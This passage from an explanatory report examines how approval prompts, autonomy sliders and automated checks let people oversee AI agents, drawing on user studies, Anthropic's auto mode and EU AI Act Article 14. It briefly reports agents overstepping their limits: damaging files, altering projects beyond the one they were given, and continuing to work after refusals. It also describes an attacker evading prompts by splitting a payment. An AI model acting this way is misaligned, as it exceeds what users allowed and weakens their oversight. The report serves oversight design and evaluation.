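Skimming routine requests and stopping at deletions is a sensible way to save attention only if people do stop, and Anthropic's testers mostly didn't. People tend to overrate their own care, so the 76.6% figure probably reflects what practitioners think deserves attention more than what they notice on a busy day. One interviewee said he read nothing when he had three hours to deliver.

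Some users respond to repeated prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions had gone through without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt had too little information, with some overlap. Such reports can't be used to estimate how often damage occurs, because people don't report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

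### Answers between yes and no

Many agents now offer more than two answers when they ask for approval. The most common addition in Wang and colleagues' survey lets the user approve an action once, for the session or permanently. These options let her choose how long the approval lasts, but not express how sure she is. When she chooses "always", she is in effect writing a standing rule in the middle of a task, when she most wants the interruption to end. Each such choice also gives the agent more freedom, and only two of the 21 systems offered a way to reduce it again.

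Some people clearly use the "don't ask again" option, but Anthropic counts them together with users who bypassed permissions altogether, so we can't tell from its figure how many there are. By contrast, 22.4% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents refuse blanket permission and prefer to answer each time. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people also approve out of fatigue or haste. Software that learns from past answers could easily miss this, because a program that always predicted "yes" would be right about 97% of Claude Code's prompts without learning anything about what users want.

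Approving with edits lets the user correct the part of an action that is wrong. With the invoices, she could replace the attachment and still send the email. LangChain offers this choice, but it helps only if she notices which part needs changing. Similarly, she can narrow the scope of an action, for example by letting the agent change one folder when it has asked for the whole project. Salerno and colleagues found that 81.3% of their respondents were more willing to approve access with clear limits, and 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and it changed others too.

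Asking users why they refused an action would make refusals more informative. An agent that can't do something one way will often try another. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, but if she objected to the aim, the agent will seem to be ignoring her. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest separate answers for "you may not read my password file" and "do not attempt anything that needs my password". Devin, a coding agent, and Microsoft's agent framework already let users attach comments when they review a plan or a checkpoint.

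Wang and colleagues catalogued these answers but did not test them on users. The experiments described above changed what people saw or when they decided, but people could still only answer yes or no. There is therefore little evidence on whether people would edit or narrow a request carefully or just use these options to dismiss the prompt faster. A simple test would be to plant an action that is right except for one detail, such as the recipient of an email, and give half of the participants an edit button. The button would be worth having if those participants let fewer wrong actions through without refusing more of the right ones.

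### Keeping approval for the actions that matter

Users often miss problems when most prompts are routine. This is a good reason to stop asking them about routine actions, but a weaker reason to stop asking altogether, because sometimes only the user knows what she meant. Wang and colleagues argue that users' instructions are often ambiguous and leave out facts about their situation, and that a more capable model can't supply information it never received. They also argue that an attacker who deceives the agent may be able to deceive the model that checks it.

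Anthropic's own results support the first argument. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what employees wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request without meaning to let it overwrite the code's history. If she read the approval prompt, she would know immediately that she hadn't agreed to that.

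Wang and colleagues' argument from industry practice has held up less well. They found that, as of April 2026, no system in their survey let a model alone decide whether an action was safe. Since then, Anthropic has made auto mode the default, so a model now makes most of those decisions for many users. But Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it concedes in the earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

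*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes matching the check to the action's impact. An agent could browse freely if it keeps a log, while payments, deletions and messages to outsiders would generally need a preview or explicit approval. This would also make each prompt more likely to concern a dangerous action. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a filter sends the user nine of the dangerous ones and 99 of the safe ones. She sees 108 prompts, and one in 12 concerns a dangerous action, instead of one in 100 if she were asked about everything. If the 108 prompts were chosen at random, she would see only about one dangerous action, and the other nine would run without her seeing them. In a simulation that assumed people grow more likely to approve with every prompt, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also found that asking less often helps only if the remaining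 prompts are the important ones.

Showing fewer prompts won't by itself make people careful, since even early in a session Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. The remaining prompts also have to explain what is at stake. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone and how. The best prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study took 33 seconds each. At that rate, reviewing 300 actions would take nearly three hours, but reviewing three would take less than two minutes.

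Even a careful answer covers only the action in the prompt. In the simulation, an attacker who split a payment into small pieces succeeded every time unless the total was capped, because no single piece was large enough to trigger a prompt. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved seven of 30 dangerous actions with the full log, and just as many when the prompt also described the combined effect.

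## How systems turn a human setting into behaviour

A user's autonomy setting and the way the software uses it determine which actions require her permission. In one design, the software estimates the risk of each action, runs those below a threshold and asks the user about the rest. If she sets the threshold with a slider, she has graded control, but the effect of each position depends on which actions the agent tries to take.

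### A graded slider that works like a switch

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day. The software estimates a risk below 0.05 for 90 of them, between 0.05 and 0.9 for 6, and above 0.9 for 4. If the user raises the threshold for prompting her from 0.2 to 0.8, she crosses more than half of the slider but removes at most 6 prompts. If she lowers it from 0.05 to 0, she adds 90. In practice she can choose between 10 or fewer prompts and a prompt for every action.

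If a user would set the slider to 0.3 on Monday and 0.6 on Tuesday, the inconsistency hardly matters, because few actions have a risk between those two values.

A designer who wants every step of the slider to have an effect could let it set the number of prompts instead, for example by asking about the riskiest 5 actions in every 100. But if 20 of those 100 were dangerous, 15 would run without a prompt, and if none were, the agent would still ask about 5 harmless ones. A fixed list of actions that always need approval would prevent the worst of these errors.

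Some software detects risk without grading it. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, a language model judged only whether each of the agent's messages contained sensitive information. A system with this kind of detector can ask the user about every message, only flagged messages, or none, so a ten-point slider would give the user no more control than a three-option setting.

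### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out how software can choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in her calendar. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability p that she wanted this help. Each option then has an expected value:

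expected value = p × value if wanted + (1 − p) × value if unwanted

The software should choose the option with the highest one. These invented values use the paper's scale from 0 to 1:

| | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With these values, doing nothing is best when p is below 29%, asking is best between 29% and 89%, and acting is best above 89%. If the user is concentrating on something else and this lowers the value of asking by 0.2, asking is best only between 57% and 67%. If it lowers the value by 0.3, asking is never best.

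LookOut let users enter the values or set the two thresholds directly, so it already had something like an autonomy slider. Horvitz doesn't report testing how well people set it. He recommends that software do less when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the right week. An agent could similarly leave an email as a draft when it isn't sure the user wants to send it.

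### A rule for permission prompts

With a permission prompt, the agent has already chosen an action, and the software only has to decide whether to run it at once or ask first. Now let p be the chance that the action is unwanted, L the loss if an unwanted action runs, h the share of unwanted actions that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of interrupting her. The expected costs are:

cost without asking = p × L

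cost with asking = c + p × (1 − h) × L

Asking is cheaper when

p × h × L > c

so the threshold for p is c / (h × L). If the loss is $100 and an interruption costs $0.50, the software should ask a perfect reviewer about every action with more than a 0.5% chance of being unwanted. If she catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did with a planted dangerous command, the threshold rises to about 3.7%.

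The higher threshold doesn't make the actions below it safer. An action with a 3% chance of a $100 loss has an expected cost of $3. Asking the inattentive reviewer would save an expected 41 cents but cost 50 cents, so the rule lets the action run and the user bears the $3 expected cost. Improving the prompt or making the action reversible would help her more than removing the prompt. If a backup reduced the loss to $3, asking this reviewer would not be worthwhile even if the action were certain to be unwanted.

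The rule can also help determine how much detail to show. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people caught 45% of dangerous actions in a median of 16 seconds with a short description, and 76% in 33 seconds with the fullest prompt. If 16 seconds of a person's time costs $0.50 and the loss is $100, the fullest prompt is worth the extra time only when p is above about 1.7%. Between about 1.1% and 1.7%, the short description is better, and below that it is better not to ask.

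### What the rule leaves out

The software has to estimate p. If it estimates 0.3% when the true chance is 3%, it will run the action even when the reviewer is perfect, and the expected loss will be ten times what it calculated. An attacker who can mislead the software can cause such errors deliberately, but errors are also common without an attacker. The detector in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* missed 61 of about 376 messages that disclosed something sensitive. An agent that prompts the user only when its detector finds a risk would have sent those 61 messages without asking.

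Expected cost also treats a 1% chance of losing $10,000 as equal to a certain loss of $100. A large company might accept that, but someone who could lose the only copy of her thesis probably shouldn't. For losses that nobody can reverse or repay, a designer could require approval no matter how low the estimated risk is.

The value of h can also vary for the same reviewer. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, which would raise the threshold to 10%. The threshold determines how many prompts people see, which may affect how carefully they read, so a designer has to measure h with the threshold in place.

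Finally, reviewers sometimes refuse good actions by mistake. If a reviewer catches every bad action but also refuses 10% of good ones, and each mistaken refusal costs $2, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 0.7%. This correction is small, but it grows quickly if refusals disrupt long tasks.

### Systems that adjust their own autonomy

An agent that asks only about risky actions follows the same general idea without all these calculations. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, 450 people used an agent that spoke for them in a simulated meeting or family discussion. Beforehand, they listed three things they didn't want the others to know. The researchers combined three levels of autonomy with three levels of access to personal information, giving nine groups of 50 people.

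When the agent had full access, people whose agent asked only about detected risks were less worried about privacy than people whose agent always asked, by 0.79 points on a seven-point scale, and their trust was 0.49 points higher. But when the agent had no personal information, in the same statistical model, privacy concern was about one point higher with the agent that asked selectively. The advantage of asking selectively therefore seems to depend on the agent having personal information to reveal. When it had none, people may have wanted the chance to check each message.

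The researchers also conclude that selective asking helped people notice leaks, but its lead of three people over always asking could easily be chance. With full access, every agent leaked at least one secret. Of the 50 people in each group, 34 noticed with selective asking, 31 when the agent always asked and 29 when it never did. Only 28 of the 34 removed something sensitive from a message, compared with 30 of the 31 whose agent always asked. The researchers had also replaced 14 participants for whom the warnings had malfunctioned, so the experiment shows selective asking at its best. It is reasonable evidence that people with something to hide feel more comfortable with selective asking, but not that they protect their secrets better.

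*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) tested an agent that changed its autonomy during a computer game. Fifty people sorted books and documents with a simulated robot in three eight-minute rounds. The robot either kept to one of four levels of autonomy or switched between them. The adaptive robot, for example, brought its partner a label if it was confident about which colour they needed, and asked if it wasn't.

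| Robot's autonomy | Mean score | Questions or suggestions | Share answered or accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 206 | 0 | – |
| Low | 197 | 2,181 | 27% |
| Moderate | 203 | 1,134 | 66% |
| High | 211 | 140 | 16% |
| Adaptive | 220 | 622 | 42% |

According to the paper's summary, teams with the adaptive robot performed best, but none of the differences in score was statistically significant. The adaptive robot's lead over the highly autonomous one was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take roughly 250 people per group, and this study had ten. The adaptive and highly autonomous robots did help their teams accept significantly more deliveries, which required someone to answer a doorbell in time.

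The number of questions is more informative than the scores. The robot with low autonomy asked for instructions roughly nine times a minute, and people ignored nearly three-quarters of its questions. Some said they missed questions while busy with their own work, and answering meant moving a hand from the keyboard to the mouse. An agent that asks questions this frequently offers its user more control than she can use.

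In a larger comparison, Geninatti Cossatin, Ferrero and colleagues (*The autonomy equation*, 2026) had 230 people use office software without AI automation, with an agent that asked before acting, or with an agent that did low-stakes tasks by itself. With either agent, over 82% of the actions taken were correct, compared with 65% without one. The more autonomous agent completed 63% of the required actions, while people without an agent completed 14%.

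Higher accuracy can still come with more mistakes in total. For every 100 required actions, those percentages imply about 14 correct and 8 wrong actions without AI, and 63 correct and up to 14 wrong with the more autonomous agent. The extra mistakes are acceptable if they are easy to correct. Geninatti Cossatin and colleagues judged that the agent that asked before acting struck the best balance between productivity and people's wish for control. People's trust in that agent also depended least on their general need for control or readiness to trust, so it is a sensible starting point for users the designer knows nothing about.

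### Choices for the designer

These results and the research on scales, steering and prompts support some design choices better than others. In this table, "tested" means an experiment compared the choice with an alternative or measured its effect, and "inferred" means the case for it rests on reasoning from other evidence.

| Design choice | Support |
|---|---|
| A small number of steps | Tested on rating scales and a robot arm's dial |
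| Steps named by their consequences | Inferred |
| Separate settings by kind of action | Tested with four broad kinds, with poor results; narrower kinds inferred |
| Preview of affected past actions | Inferred |
| Comparisons in place of absolute ratings | Tested for tones, robot behaviour and model answers; inferred for autonomy |
| Deliberate defaults | Effect of starting positions tested, with mixed results; best default inferred |
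| Separate stop control | Inferred from machine safety |
| Finer controls for trained users | Tested in forecasting; inferred for agents |

The office robot's designers used four levels of autonomy instead of the ten in a well-known older scheme because, with ten, people would have had to keep revising their idea of what the robot might do. Users can keep track of an agent's behaviour more easily when a setting is called "asks before emailing anyone new" rather than "level 3", since they can check whether the agent behaves that way. The software then has to enforce the behaviour the name describes, which it can't do reliably if the setting is only a sentence in a language model's instructions.

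The asking rule is a strong reason to have separate settings for different kinds of action. If one mistake costs $1 and another $10,000, their thresholds should differ by a factor of 10,000, so no single slider position suits both. Yet Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" when each rule had to cover a broad kind of action. Narrower categories would fit their opinions better, but hardly anyone will fill in 40 settings. The software could start with a few categories and offer to split one only after the user has given different answers for actions within it.

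A preview would show the user what a new setting means before she accepts it. LookOut had a simple version in manual mode, where it could display a red check mark whenever it would have acted by itself, and the user could point at the icon to see what it would have done. An agent's settings page could list the actions from the past week that the new setting would have treated differently, either by running them without a prompt or by requiring one. In the example with 100 actions, the list for a move from 0.2 to 0.8 has at most six entries, few enough to read. But an uneventful week would make the freest setting look harmless, so the preview should include some invented dangerous actions, clearly marked as examples.

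Software could also learn a user's threshold by showing her pairs of past actions and asking which one she would rather have been asked to approve. Her answers would rank the actions but wouldn't show where in the ranking she wants prompts to start. She would still have to answer a few questions about single actions, preferably ones near the middle of the ranking, such as "Would you want to be asked about this one?"

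The robot study cites a field experiment on defaults by Alan and colleagues, in which software could switch people's electricity tariffs. Half of the participants raised its autonomy to an intermediate level, the other half kept the lowest level, and nobody chose full autonomy. A designer should therefore choose a default that suits people who never open the settings page, and record whether each user has confirmed it, because the company may otherwise mistake an untouched default for consent.

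An autonomy setting governs later actions, so moving a slider from 8 to 2 may not affect a command that is already running. A stop control is meant to interrupt that command. Horvitz made quick termination one of his design principles, and Bengio and colleagues list interruptibility separately from human oversight among ten principles for managing agents. Like the enabling switch on an industrial robot, a stop control should stop the machine without asking the user to confirm. It should also work at every autonomy setting.

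The case for a small number of steps is weaker for people who are trained, get feedback and manage many agents. In the Good Judgment Project, rounding forecasts to seven levels made even ordinary forecasters' predictions less accurate. Small changes to a threshold also matter more at scale. If a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day with the same spread of risks as in the earlier example, 6,000 of them have risk estimates between 0.05 and 0.9. If those estimates are evenly spaced, moving the threshold by 0.01 changes about 70 prompts a day, and a security team can look up how those actions turned out. Such a team could reasonably have a numeric threshold for each kind of action, while everyone else sees a few named steps. LookOut similarly combined default values with numbers that users could change.

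### What European law requires

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text). The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. Developers can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it (the deployer) to put in place.

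As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

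For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

The article does not require a slider or any other graded control. It requires effective oversight, which is harder to provide than the stop button it also requires, because people who approve a prompt without reading it have little more than a formal power to refuse. It requires only that people be able to remain aware of automation bias, and a warning notice may not change how they behave. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also note that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers.

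The requirements don't apply yet because the AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the listed uses. An agent that sorts one person's email is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that a company uses to screen job applicants could.

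### A test of the interface

A team can check a graded control before release with about 20 people from its intended audience and a record of what the agent has done. The team should describe two agents to these people, one with harmless tasks and one that could do real damage, and ask them to choose a setting for each. The same people should choose again a week later. For half of them, the control should start low the first time and high the second, and for the other half the order should be reversed.

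The spread of the differences between each person's two answers shows how noisy the settings are:

noise = standard deviation of the differences / √2

If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, the noise is about 1 point, so a move from 6 to 7 isn't good evidence of a change of mind. Reducing the slider to seven positions would then lose little, but reducing it to four would raise the typical error by about 39%. With 20 people, the noise estimate will typically be off by about 16%, which is accurate enough to choose between four positions and seven but not between six and seven.

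Settings can be reliable without being valid, so the team should also check that people give the dangerous agent less freedom than the harmless one. If settings change with the starting position, they partly reflect the default the team chose.

Next, the team runs the recorded actions through the software at every setting and counts how many are treated differently from one setting to the next. In the earlier example of 100 actions, at most six fall between 0.05 and 0.9. Thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 give eight steps from one setting to the next, so at least two steps change nothing, and the team can merge the settings on either side of them. If the setting goes into a language model's instructions, the model may behave differently between runs at the same setting, so the team should run each setting several times and keep a step only if it changes behaviour more than a repeat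 run does.

The last part of the test is to plant a few unwanted actions in a realistic task and count how many get through at each setting. A stricter setting that produces three times as many prompts may let more unwanted actions through if people stop reading the prompts. The team should repeat this count after a month of ordinary use, when participants are no longer trying to do well in a test.
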